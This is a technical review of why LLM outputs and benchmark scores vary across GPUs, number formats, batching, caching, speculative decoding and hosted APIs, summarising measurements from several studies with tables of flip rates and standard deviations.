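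Some texts still differ in FP32. On the hard programming problems, the reasoning models wrote at least two different texts for 24 and 30 percent of the problems. The texts began to differ much later than in BF16, after an average of 5,808 and 3,833 matching tokens instead of 44 and 32, and the scores varied by only about half a point. The share of MATH500 problems with differing texts in FP32 is uncertain, because the main text of the paper gives 2.2 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the appendix gives 5.8 percent.

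### Averaging over random samples

Researchers often evaluate reasoning models by randomly sampling several answers to each problem and reporting the average accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested whether this removes the variation across platforms, using the six A100 platforms. The figures below are standard deviations of the average accuracy across those platforms on AIME'24 in BF16, in percentage points.

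| Model | Greedy, one run | Average of 16 samples | Average of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.44 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.87 | 1.51 | 0.88 |

Averaging over several runs greatly reduces the effect of changing the platform, and what remains is about as large as ordinary sampling noise. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ten random seeds and found a standard deviation of 6.3 points on AIME'24. An average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of 6.3/√n, which is 1.6 points for 16 runs and 0.8 for 64.

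FP32 helps less with sampling than with greedy decoding. With 64 samples, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score varied by 0.74 points across six platforms in FP32. This was more than in BF16, but with so few platforms the difference may be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers are much shorter, scored 11.25 percent on all six platforms in FP32.

A score can also repeat perfectly without being representative. With greedy decoding in FP32, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems (43 percent) every time, while about 54 percent of its sampled answers were right. Greedy decoding in BF16 averaged 46 percent on the same GPUs, so most of this gap probably comes from greedy decoding rather than the number format.

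### Five compute clusters

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five compute clusters with different GPU types and amounts of memory. Even after averaging over several seeds, AIME'24 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model. They saw similar differences on AMC'23, a competition benchmark with 40 problems.

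Hardware may account for only part of these gaps. In the paper's main results, these models' scores have standard deviations of 4.6 to 7.7 points across seeds, so an average over ten seeds has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.4 points. Among five such averages computed on identical clusters, the highest would typically exceed the lowest by three to six points.

The software that prompts the model and grades its answers can also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation frameworks on the same hardware with the same seeds. One model scored 26.6 percent in both, and another scored 22.2 percent in one and 17.7 percent in the other. They describe such differences as generally 1 to 2 points. This one is 4.5 points, which is still little more than one problem, averaged over three seeds.

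Differences of this size can exceed the gains a paper reports. The OpenRS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks over the DeepSeek model they started from. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' ten-seed tests on AIME'24, the three OpenRS models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent, while the DeepSeek model scored 28.7. DeepScaleR, which starts from the same model, scored 37.0 percent, and its advantage held up on other benchmarks.

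### GPU type, GPU count and batch size separately

The 12-platform experiment changes three factors together, so its overall spread can't show which matters most, but some of its results differ in only one factor. On two A100s in BF16, changing only the batch size moved R1-Distill-Qwen-7B between 11 and 14 correct answers on AIME'24. On four L40S GPUs, the scores at the three batch sizes had a standard deviation of 13.47 percentage points, which on a 30-problem test means the best and worst were seven or eight problems apart.

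Each of these comparisons rests on three scores, and Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in them. They therefore measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied while the texts still matched. In BF16 the standard deviation was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. In FP16 it was roughly seven times smaller, close to the eightfold reduction expected from three extra significant bits. The A100 varied slightly more than the L40S. Four L40S GPUs usually gave more variation than two, but this was not true of the A100.

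In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) varied only the type of GPU. They ran three models on a single A100, L40S or H100, with the same software and a batch size of 32. In BF16 with greedy decoding, at least two of the GPUs produced different text for between 31 and 100 percent of the problems in each benchmark.

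Cooper and colleagues also repeated the runs on the same GPU with different seeds. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, but up to 25 percent of the pairs of texts differed, which they attribute to changes in batch composition. On MATH500, texts differed between GPUs for 80 to 93 percent of problems, and between repeated runs in 14 to 25 percent of pairs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the role of the GPU, because a problem counts as different if any pair of GPUs disagrees.

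Cooper and colleagues also found that the prompt template of their Llama model inserts the current date, so runs on different days use different prompts. When their tests ran past midnight, the date change alone caused apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6 percent of the problems. They held the date constant for all the results they report.

A larger batch does not necessarily change an answer more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the solo run at token 58, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched the solo run completely. The test used only one prompt, so it can't show how often this happens.

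### Changes in probability before a token changes

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) studied token probabilities. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 and on Huawei's Ascend 910, always in BF16 on one chip. Each model answered a general-knowledge question while processing 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions in the same batch. They ran each of ten questions 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step until the texts diverged.

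About 90 percent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent over the 50 runs, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. Most of the stable probabilities were close to zero. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied much more, although the underlying logits varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities.

The formula for turning logits into probabilities explains this. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, and the gap between their logits changes by a small amount Δ, the probability p of either token changes by about

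p(1 − p) × Δ

With Δ = 0.125, the BF16 step from the earlier examples, a probability of 50 percent changes by about 3.1 percentage points and one of 99 percent by only about 0.12. A step of this size therefore hardly affects a model that gives nearly all the probability to one token each time.

The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips and across Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Fu and colleagues conclude that when benchmark scores vary more for one model than for another, the cause is probably how often no next token is clearly the most likely, and how long the answers are. Their experiment compares each chip only with itself, so it can't show whether an A100 and an H200 produce the same results. Neither they nor Yuan and colleagues tested a model with close to 70 billion weights.

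Fu and colleagues found more variation at larger batch sizes, while Yuan and colleagues usually found less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different kinds of variation. Fu and colleagues measured variation between runs on the same chip at each batch size. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probabilities changed when they varied the type and number of GPUs at a fixed batch size.

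Cooper and colleagues connect these small changes to the number of swapped tokens. They measured the leading token's advantage over the runner-up in logits, and how much that advantage changed between GPUs. In BF16 the median change was 0.063. For small values of x, the share of positions where the advantage is below x was between 0.06x and 0.17x, depending on the model. Only changes in one direction can cause a swap, so the chance of a swap per token is roughly

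½ × (0.06 to 0.17) × 0.063 ≈ 0.002 to 0.005

That is one swap in about 200 to 500 tokens, consistent with the estimate of at least 1 in 400 from the Feynman experiment. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation more fully and put the result into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^T. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5 over 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method, so the formula is a fair guide despite its simplifying assumption.

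### Images and diffusion models

In image generators, the effect depends heavily on how the model builds its output. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, fixed the prompt and seed and compared images that six models generated alone and in a batch. Exact repeats always matched bit for bit, so the differences came from the batch. The table gives the average structural similarity between the two images in BF16 for runs with 100 prompts, where 1 means identical.

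| Model | How it makes an image | Similarity, alone and in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | Removes noise in steps (diffusion) | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | Diffusion | 0.999 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Diffusion | 0.875 |
| Emu3.5 | One token at a time | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, greedy, RTX 6000 Ada | One token at a time | 0.418 |

At batch sizes from 8 to 32, every image from HiDream-O1 was identical to the one it generated alone. No other model in the table produced an exact match. The models that choose one token at a time changed most, as expected if a change to an early token affects everything after it. HiDream-O1 was no longer stable in an 8-bit floating-point format, where the similarity fell to 0.686.

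Conde and colleagues found that how much the GPU matters compared with batching depends on the model. For Janus-Pro-7B, moving from an RTX A6000 to an RTX 6000 Ada changed the images about as much as batching did. For Qwen-Image-2.1, changing the GPU had a smaller effect than batching. The batched images were usually different but equally good. A few were visibly worse, such as a scoreboard from Qwen-Image-2.1 with wrong or corrupted digits.

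Diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, are also affected by the choice of GPU. *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that their accuracy differed between the L40, Pro6000, A100 and RTX 4090 under identical settings. In FP32, the L40 and A100 gave nearly identical results. Prompt wording can also have a large effect, as two prompts with the same meaning gave 78.5 and 67.9 percent on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

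### Random noise or a shift in one direction

Averaging over more runs will bring platforms' scores together if the platforms only add random noise, but not if one platform makes a model consistently better or worse. The standard deviations from Yuan and colleagues imply that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average BF16 score on AIME'24 differed by about 5 points between the A100 and the L40S. Each average covers only six scores, and these vary so much that a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

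The sampled scores for R1-Distill-Llama-8B weren't consistently higher in one precision either. Averaged over the six A100 platforms, the model scored 42.7 percent in BF16 and 43.9 percent in FP32 on AIME'24, but 84.8 percent in BF16 and 83.8 percent in FP32 on MATH500.

A small shift would be hard to detect on a benchmark like AIME'24. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 6√(2/n). A tester would need 288 runs on each platform for a one-point shift to be twice that error.

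## Experiments that separate the sources of noise in one serving engine

Two runs can disagree on many questions and still get the same total score, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong mostly cancel out. A tester therefore learns more by comparing the runs question by question. The flip rate is the share of questions whose grade differs between the runs. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, compared two runs on 3,380 questions and found that 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong. The flip rate was 3.7 percent, but accuracy rose by only 0.06 percentage points.

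Some grades flip even when nothing about the system has changed. To find out whether a new setting matters, the tester must first measure this noise floor, whose size depends on what the tester repeats.

### Nine changes to one configuration

Rane ran Qwen3-4B in vLLM on one RTX 5070 Ti with greedy decoding. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH500, the multi-subject knowledge test MMLU, and two programming benchmarks. Rane ran the reference configuration five times, each in a fresh process, keeping the requests in the same order for three runs and shuffling them for the other two. Rane also did nine more runs, each with one setting changed.

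Seven of the nine changes are "exact" features, which wouldn't alter the greedy output if computers didn't round:

- Prefix caching reuses stored keys and values when a prompt starts the same way as an earlier one.
- Chunked prefill spreads the processing of a long prompt over several steps.
- A lower limit on simultaneous requests, 16 instead of 128, makes the batches smaller.
- Turning off CUDA graphs makes the engine launch kernels individually instead of replaying a recorded sequence.
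- Speculative decoding uses a cheap method to guess several tokens, which the model then checks in one pass. Rane tested three ways of guessing.

The other two changes reduce precision. One stores the key-value cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and the other stores the weights in FP8. Rane then repeated all the runs in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, whose kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

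| Change | Grades flipped | Texts changed | Accuracy change (points) | Grades flipped, batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 1.38% | 24.6% | – | 0 |
| Shuffled requests | 1.72% | 29.0% | +0.22 | 0 |
| Prefix caching | 1.62% | 29.6% | −0.02 | 0 |
| Chunked prefill | 1.60% | 29.2% | +0.10 | 0 |
| At most 16 requests at once | 1.47% | 28.5% | −0.23 | 0 |
| No CUDA graphs | 1.77% | 31.0% | +0.13 | 0 |
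| Speculation, repeated phrases | 1.78% | 29.5% | −0.02 | 0 |
| Speculation, EAGLE-3 | 1.63% | 29.3% | +0.42 | 0 |
| Speculation, small draft model | 1.68% | 29.0% | +0.28 | 0 |
| FP8 cache | 3.36% | 54.2% | +0.13 | 3.91% |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 55.4% | −0.29 | 3.43% |

With ordinary kernels, restarting the engine flipped about 47 of the 3,380 grades, and shuffling the requests flipped about 58. The exact features flipped about as many as shuffling did. The FP8 cache flipped twice as many, but its accuracy was almost the same, so checking only accuracy would have missed the difference.

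In one GSM8K problem, all three restarts gave the correct answer, 26. With prefix caching on, the text was identical for the first 46 percent of its characters. Then the model inserted an extra word into a sentence, and the calculation that followed gave 13.

### Which noise floor to use

Before the experiment, Rane decided that an exact feature would count as flipping answers if its flip rate exceeded the restart floor by more than chance would explain, while accuracy stayed within one point. Three of the seven features met this rule, but so did both shuffled runs, which had the same settings as the reference. When Rane used the shuffled runs as the floor, none of the seven features met the rule.

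The reordering floor is the better standard for a live service, because users don't send their requests in a fixed order. The comparison can still miss small effects. Rane tested each feature only once, and the results don't rule out a feature raising the flip rate by as much as about 0.3 points.

The floor is uncertain. Between pairs of the three restarts, 25 grades flipped in one pair, 62 in another and, judging by the average, about 53 in the third. Rane built an automatic test that rejects a configuration with too many flips. When the pair with 25 flips was used as the floor, the test rejected the remaining restart, even though it had the same configuration. Rane therefore recommends at least three reference runs.

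Another way to measure the noise floor is to add a small rounding error on purpose. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) did this to test a more compact cache. One extra 16-bit rounding changed 3 of 432 final answers, and the compact cache changed 2. The generated text changed much more often, on 17.4 percent of questions with the extra rounding and 21.5 percent with the compact cache. With so few changed answers, the test could only have detected a large effect on grades.

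Flip rates also depend on the benchmark. In Rane's shuffled runs, about 6 percent of grades flipped on MATH500, where the model writes long solutions, but less than half a percent flipped on MMLU. Answer length predicted a flip almost as well as how close the answer's tokens came to a tie. The FP8 formats stood out most on MMLU, where they flipped about 2.6 percent of grades, while no exact feature flipped more than 0.41 percent.

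### How batch-invariant mode identifies the cause

A serving feature can change an answer by changing the batch shape, or by changing the calculation itself through lower precision or a bug. Batch-invariant kernels remove only the effect of batch shape.

In Rane's batch-invariant runs, every restart, both shuffled runs and all seven exact features produced the same text for all 3,380 questions. So the features and the shuffling had changed answers only by changing the order of addition. FP8 still flipped 3.4 to 3.9 percent of grades, so its effect comes from lower precision.

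The new kernels would also have removed any race between threads, as in the Feynman experiment, so batching may not have caused every flip between restarts. But the result rules out a bug in the exact features that changed this model's output on these questions.

A noise floor of zero also makes testing easier, because any remaining flip must come from the change under test. In this mode, the FP8 cache lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 0.11. The cache may therefore slightly reduce accuracy, an effect that didn't show up in the runs with ordinary kernels.

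### Four GPUs, request order and the compile cache

Rane used only one GPU. In *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From*, Ronan (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 2,244 questions on four GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation: the GB300 for data centres, the RTX PRO 6000 for workstations, the GB10 for small desktop computers, and the RTX 5080 for gaming PCs. Ronan used vLLM's offline engine, which takes requests from a program instead of over a network, and kept its scheduling limits constant.

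| What changed | Grades flipped |
|---|---|
| Restart, on the GB300, RTX PRO 6000 and GB10 | 0 to 0.013% |
| Restart, on the RTX 5080 | 2.7% |
| Different GPU | 3.8 to 5.0% |
| Shuffled requests | 3.7 to 4.6% |
| Empty compile cache | up to 4.7% |
| Fresh live servers, 96 requests at a time | 4.7 to 6.1% |

On three of the GPUs, a restart almost never changed a grade. Moving to another GPU flipped about 4 percent of grades, and shuffling the requests on the same GPU flipped about as many. A tester who measured only the effect of restarts before changing GPUs might wrongly conclude that the hardware has an unusually large effect.

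vLLM compiles parts of a model into GPU code and saves the result in a compile cache for the next start. If the cache is missing, the engine compiles them again and may end up with different kernels. Autotuning is a likely reason, because it picks kernels by timing them. Cooper and colleagues repeated an identical autotuning search on one GPU and got a different choice for one of nine matrix shapes. Across an A100, an L40S and an H100, the search made the same choice for only three of the nine.

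In an earlier, exploratory test on the GB300, Ronan sent the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, twice to one running server. The model was a smaller Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. Between the two runs, 32.0 percent of the responses matched exactly, and 8.3 percent of the grades changed between right and wrong. Ronan estimates that noise of this size gives the difference between two runs' scores a standard error of about 0.4 points with 6,016 questions and 1.9 points with 250.

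The GB300 was much noisier in this test than in the later one, where it was almost perfectly repeatable. Ronan traced most of the difference to dynamic batching, since small changes in when requests arrive produce different batches. The same server reproduced every text when it received one request at a time, and so did the offline engine.

Rane's flip rate for shuffled requests was less than half of Ronan's, although both used a Qwen3 model of the same size. The choice of questions could explain this, given how much Rane's rates varied between benchmarks. So it makes little sense to compare Ronan's 3.8 to 5.0 percent for a change of GPU with Rane's 1.38 percent for a restart. The noise floor for each effect should be measured on the same questions as the effect.

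### Why some GPUs repeat and others don't

Restarts flipped hardly any grades on three of Ronan's GPUs, but they flipped 2.7 percent on the RTX 5080 and 1.38 percent on Rane's RTX 5070 Ti. Both are consumer cards with 16 GB of memory, while the other three GPUs have at least 96 GB. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take up about 8 GB in BF16, which leaves little room for the key-value cache on a 16 GB card.

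When the cache fills up, vLLM pauses some requests and resumes them later, which is called preemption. Rane counted about 1,947 preemptions in each reference run. Other jobs were using the same GPU, so the free memory may have varied between starts. If so, the engine would pause different requests and form different batches, even with the requests in the same order.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is inferred from the hardware and preemption counts. Rane's restarts may also have begun with different compile caches, since the paper doesn't report whether the cache was kept between runs. Either way, a tester can't assume that a restart floor measured on a large GPU also holds on a small one.

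Batch-invariant mode also worked better on some GPUs than on others. With it on, Ronan's RTX PRO 6000, GB10 and RTX 5080 produced identical outputs across runs and devices. The GB300's outputs still depended on the state of the compile cache and didn't match those of any other GPU.

Batch invariance doesn't guarantee that two types of GPU will produce the same results. According to Ronan, the three matching GPUs did so because they share one table of tuned kernels. The GB300 belongs to a different hardware family within Blackwell. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's blog post about a failing vLLM test, shows that the engine's batch-invariant mode checks the GPU's family before choosing which operations to replace. This may be why the GB300 behaved differently.

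Rane's RTX 5070 Ti is also a consumer Blackwell card, so its perfect record in batch-invariant mode agrees with Ronan's results for the RTX 5080. That record is weak evidence of how the mode behaves on a GB300.

### Prefix caching with one request at a time

In Rane's ordinary runs, the noise from batching was large enough to hide any separate effect of prefix caching. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, removed that noise by sending one request at a time to an RTX 4090. With prefix caching off, two runs of each of ten configurations agreed on all 277,280 tokens and every reported probability. Any difference with caching on must therefore come from the cache.

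The main task consisted of 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model acts as an agent and uses software tools over several turns. An episode takes about ten requests, and each request includes the whole conversation so far, so caching saves a lot of computation. Patodiya counted an episode as changed if any token differed from the run without caching.

For Qwen2.5-7B in llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, caching changed 36.2 percent of episodes with 16-bit weights and 75.0 percent with 4-bit weights. Patodiya then repeated the test with the episodes in ten random orders and found averages of 37.4 and 82.5 percent, which appear in the table. The other two columns come from a run with the episodes in their standard order. They show how much caching changed the leading token's advantage over the runner-up and how often that advantage was very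 small.

| Weights | Episodes changed by caching | Median change in the leading token's advantage (logits) | Tokens with an advantage below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

Near ties were about equally common in every format, but caching disturbed the logits more when the weights had fewer bits. To find out why, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format and ran them with the 16-bit kernels. The weights kept nearly the same values, but caching changed only 33.4 percent of episodes, compared with 81.9 percent for the 4-bit version on the same four orders. So most of the extra noise comes from the kernels that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights.

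Those kernels work differently on short and long inputs. The model originally computed the keys and values of its own earlier answers one token at a time. Without the cache, it recomputes them many tokens at a time, using a different kernel. When the weights are compressed, both kernels also round the numbers passing through the network to 8 bits, which can magnify a tiny difference. Patodiya didn't test whether the rounding or the change of kernel matters more.

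The effect also occurs outside llama.cpp. In vLLM with 16-bit weights, prefix caching changed 62.5 percent of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Runs that depend on earlier requests

Patodiya also compared cached runs with each other. llama.cpp has a second cache, on by default since October 2025, that stores whole conversations in the computer's main memory. Repeating a run of the 4-bit model changed 31 of 80 episodes with this cache on and one with it off. That one was the opening episode, which had started from an empty cache in the first run but not in the second.

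To check whether any randomness remained, Patodiya put the cache into a known state before each of 100 mathematics questions. Every repeat then matched exactly, whether the model used the cache or recomputed everything. But the two methods gave different results on 2 questions at 16 bits, 43 at 8 bits, 43 at 4 bits and 60 at 3 bits. The engine was deterministic if the contents of the cache count as part of the input, but a user who sends the same request twice doesn't control those contents.

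A changed episode isn't necessarily worse. The models completed only 1.2 to 18.8 percent of the agent tasks, too few for Patodiya to measure an effect on success. On GSM8K, where they solved about nine in ten problems, caching flipped 20 of 1,300 grades, 13 of them from wrong to right. The net gain was 0.46 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to +1.15, so there is no clear sign that caching helps or hurts. The flip rate of 1.5 percent is close to those in Rane's experiment.

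Agent tasks give small differences more chances to matter. With 16-bit weights, caching changed the text for 3.5 percent of single GSM8K questions. If each of ten requests carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one change would be

1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 30%

This is not far below the 37.4 percent that Patodiya measured for agents. The calculation is only a rough guide, because tool calls and mathematical solutions differ in length, and because it gives too high a figure for 4-bit weights, predicting that nearly every episode will change.

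### Where speculative decoding adds noise

In exact arithmetic, speculative decoding gives the same greedy text as ordinary decoding, because the model keeps a guessed token only if it would have chosen that token itself. On a GPU, however, checking several tokens at once uses different kernels from computing a single token.

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how speculative decoding affects the output of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on an RTX 4090 in BF16. They generated up to 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts, first one token at a time and then with four guessed tokens per check. Speculation changed 60 percent of the texts. Batching four prompts changed 69 percent, and padding the prompts with filler tokens changed 68 percent. When they repeated the one-token method on 60 prompts, every text stayed the same.

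In every text that changed, the first difference came at a near tie between the top two tokens. The leading token was at most 0.375 logits ahead, which is three BF16 steps for logits between 16 and 32, and in 39 percent of cases the two were exactly tied. Speculative decoding changed 41 percent of the answers to GSM8K problems but 81 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where near ties were about twice as common.

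Speculative decoding could introduce errors while it checks several tokens at once, or in later steps, through the keys and values that the check leaves in the cache. Khan and Kumar R separated these two sources by forcing the model to follow the same text in each run and recording whether its preferred token changed at each of 5,253 positions.

| How the model computed the token | Positions where its preferred token changed |
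|---|---|
| Several tokens at once, ordinary cache | 40 |
| One token at a time, cache left by speculation | 42 |
| Several tokens at once, cache left by speculation | 37 |

Each source alone changed about as many tokens as both together. This makes sense if most changes happen at near ties, since a second small error can offset the first as easily as add to it. It may also help explain why a new GPU, a new request order and a new compile cache had effects of similar size in Ronan's tests.

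Because of the noise in the cache, recomputing individual tokens is not enough to make the texts match. Khan and Kumar R had the model recompute a token on its own whenever the top two candidates were within 0.375 logits of each other. Speculation still changed 58 of 100 texts, compared with 61 without recomputing. When they instead recomputed exactly the tokens where speculation had made a different choice, 49 texts still changed. All 100 texts matched only when they also rebuilt the part of the cache written since the prompt, which required 7.2 passes through the model per token instead of one.

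A method with less overhead is to process five tokens in every pass, adding filler tokens when there are no guesses to check. Text generated with and without speculation then matched on all 100 prompts. On 66 of them, it still differed from text generated with one token per pass, because one-token and five-token passes use different kernels. To test whether speculation itself changes a score, a tester should therefore process the same number of tokens per pass in both runs.

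### False alarms that look like hardware noise

Some apparent differences between platforms come from the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The date in the Llama prompt template that Cooper and colleagues used made different GPUs, and even repeated runs on one GPU, look different. It affected their corrected system as much as the ordinary one, so a tester could have wrongly concluded that the correction had failed. Their Qwen and DeepSeek templates contain no date. Comparing the exact tokens sent to each platform would reveal the problem before testers use GPU time to look for a hardware cause.

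Length limits can also turn a harmless change of wording into a different grade. The grader marks a solution wrong if slightly longer wording makes it reach the limit before stating the right answer. In Ronan's exploratory study, the limit cut off between a fifth and a quarter of the answers. Patodiya's limits cut off only 4 of 11,027 responses to the single-question mathematics tests.

The grader may not be deterministic either. The IFEval benchmark tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as a minimum word count. Ronan found that an IFEval checker in lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, fills in missing details of an instruction with random values, so the same text can pass once and fail the next time. Rane checked for this kind of problem by regrading the saved outputs of three runs, and none of the 10,140 grades changed.

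A grader that is too strict about format can also exaggerate real differences. Patodiya's original grader accepted answers only in the format the prompt requested. It marked between 13 and 37 percent of responses wrong for formatting alone, which made caching appear to flip about four times as many grades as it really did. It also reversed the ranking of the weight formats by accuracy. Patodiya corrected this by re-extracting the answers from the saved texts, without rerunning the models.

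A tester can also miss a real effect because a setting didn't do what they thought. llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place, so a tester who relied on it would have compared two cached runs. vLLM left the field for cached tokens empty in its responses even while the cache was working. Patodiya confirmed that the cache was on from the engine's log, where the share of prompt tokens found in the cache rose from 87.1 to 99.1 percent.

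## Observation of hosted services, where the tester cannot see the hardware

Rane and Ronan could trace flipped grades to request order or number format because they ran the engine themselves. Many evaluations instead send prompts to a company's API, an interface that returns text and a few fields of metadata. The tester doesn't know which GPU ran the prompt, how many other requests shared the batch, which number format and software version the provider uses, or whether any of this has changed since yesterday. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adds that providers may compress a model, watermark its output or implement the sampling settings incorrectly, possibly without telling users.

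Some providers don't offer greedy decoding. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). In that study, three runs of GPT-5 each had a success rate close to 96 percent, but the number of valid test cases varied for 10 of the 43 requirements.

When testers can't set the temperature, it's hard to tell ordinary sampling from hardware noise. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports repeated searches for personal information in ten clinical notes, using Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The accuracy score had a standard deviation of 0.002 with a Sonnet model at temperature zero and 0.018 with Opus 4.8, for which Bedrock rejects the temperature setting. The paper attributes all the variation to infrastructure, but sampling could explain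 much of the Opus figure. The Opus system also worked in several steps, which gave small differences more chances to grow.

### Repeating the same request

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic measurement of variation between runs. Five hosted models each answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. The table covers 100 college mathematics questions, with five solved examples in each prompt.

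| Model | Median accuracy | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.0% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.5% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 22% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 31.5% | 7% | 0% |

The paper's gap of about 70 points between best and worst possible performance compares two scores calculated by combining ten runs, not the scores of two actual runs. The best possible score counts a question as right if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it only if all ten did. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores are 75 and 3 percent.

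Mixtral's answers still changed far more than expected from rounding, which flips only a few percent of grades between two runs on engines that researchers control. Atil and colleagues suspect a truly random element in how the service generated text, but they couldn't check without access to the servers. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. This fits Thinking Machines Lab's later explanation that varying batch sizes cause most of the differences, although the local test changed the hardware, software and load all at once.

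In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) tested newer models with a stricter measure. They wrote 100 requests, each asking a model to rank ten candidate solutions, and sent the same bytes to four providers five times a day on two days. The middle column shows how many of the 100 rankings typically matched between two rounds on the same day.

| Model | Identical rankings | Deployment identifier in the response |
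|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | One constant value |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 different values in one day |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.5% | None |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% | None |

Rounds on different days matched about as often as rounds on the same day, so overnight updates can't explain the differences. Zhu and Zhang repeated the Qwen test on five more days, and agreement was again almost the same within a day (81.5 percent) as between days (81.0 percent). Agreement fell to 78 percent on one day, but nothing in the metadata distinguished that day from the others.

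These percentages understate how stable the models would be in most uses, because a ranking counts as a mismatch if even two of its ten candidates swap places. In an earlier Qwen test, 78 of 100 rankings matched, but the top candidate was the same in 95, and 98.6 percent of candidate pairs kept their order. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks were close to a worst case, since many candidates were nearly equal in merit.

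The deployment identifier, a field meant to show which version of the system answered, was little help in predicting whether rankings would agree. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed 85.4 percent of the time when the identifier matched and 88.4 percent when it didn't. About 12 percent of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its identifier, which contains the build, the quantization (the compressed number format) and a date, stayed the same.

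To test whether load could cause the instability, Zhu and Zhang ran an open model on their own server. When the server handled one request at a time, 1.3 percent of rankings differed between runs. With eight other streams of requests in the background, the share rose to 10.8 percent, close to DeepSeek's figure. Load alone can therefore cause instability of roughly this size, but Zhu and Zhang don't claim that it is the cause at the four companies.

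Zhu and Zhang's server ran vLLM 0.11.0 in batch-invariant mode on an RTX 4090-class card. The mode should have prevented the effect, and it gave perfectly repeatable results in Rane's tests on a newer GPU, but it may not have covered every operation in Zhu and Zhang's set-up.

### When the answers become research data

Social scientists who use language models to label large collections of text often choose open models and run them at temperature zero so that others can repeat the work. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested this practice on OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. They had eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos 100 times per sentence, using 33 hosts. Depending on the model, between 26 and 92 percent of sentences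 got the same label every time, compared with 100 percent on the researchers' own hardware.

Even the 26 percent could come from a small error rate. If each label had a 1.3 percent chance of differing from the sentence's usual label, the share of sentences with 100 matching labels would be

0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 27%

The changes probably cluster in ambiguous sentences, so the average error rate may be higher. Choosing a single host would have limited benefit, because for five of the eight models most of the variation arose within hosts.

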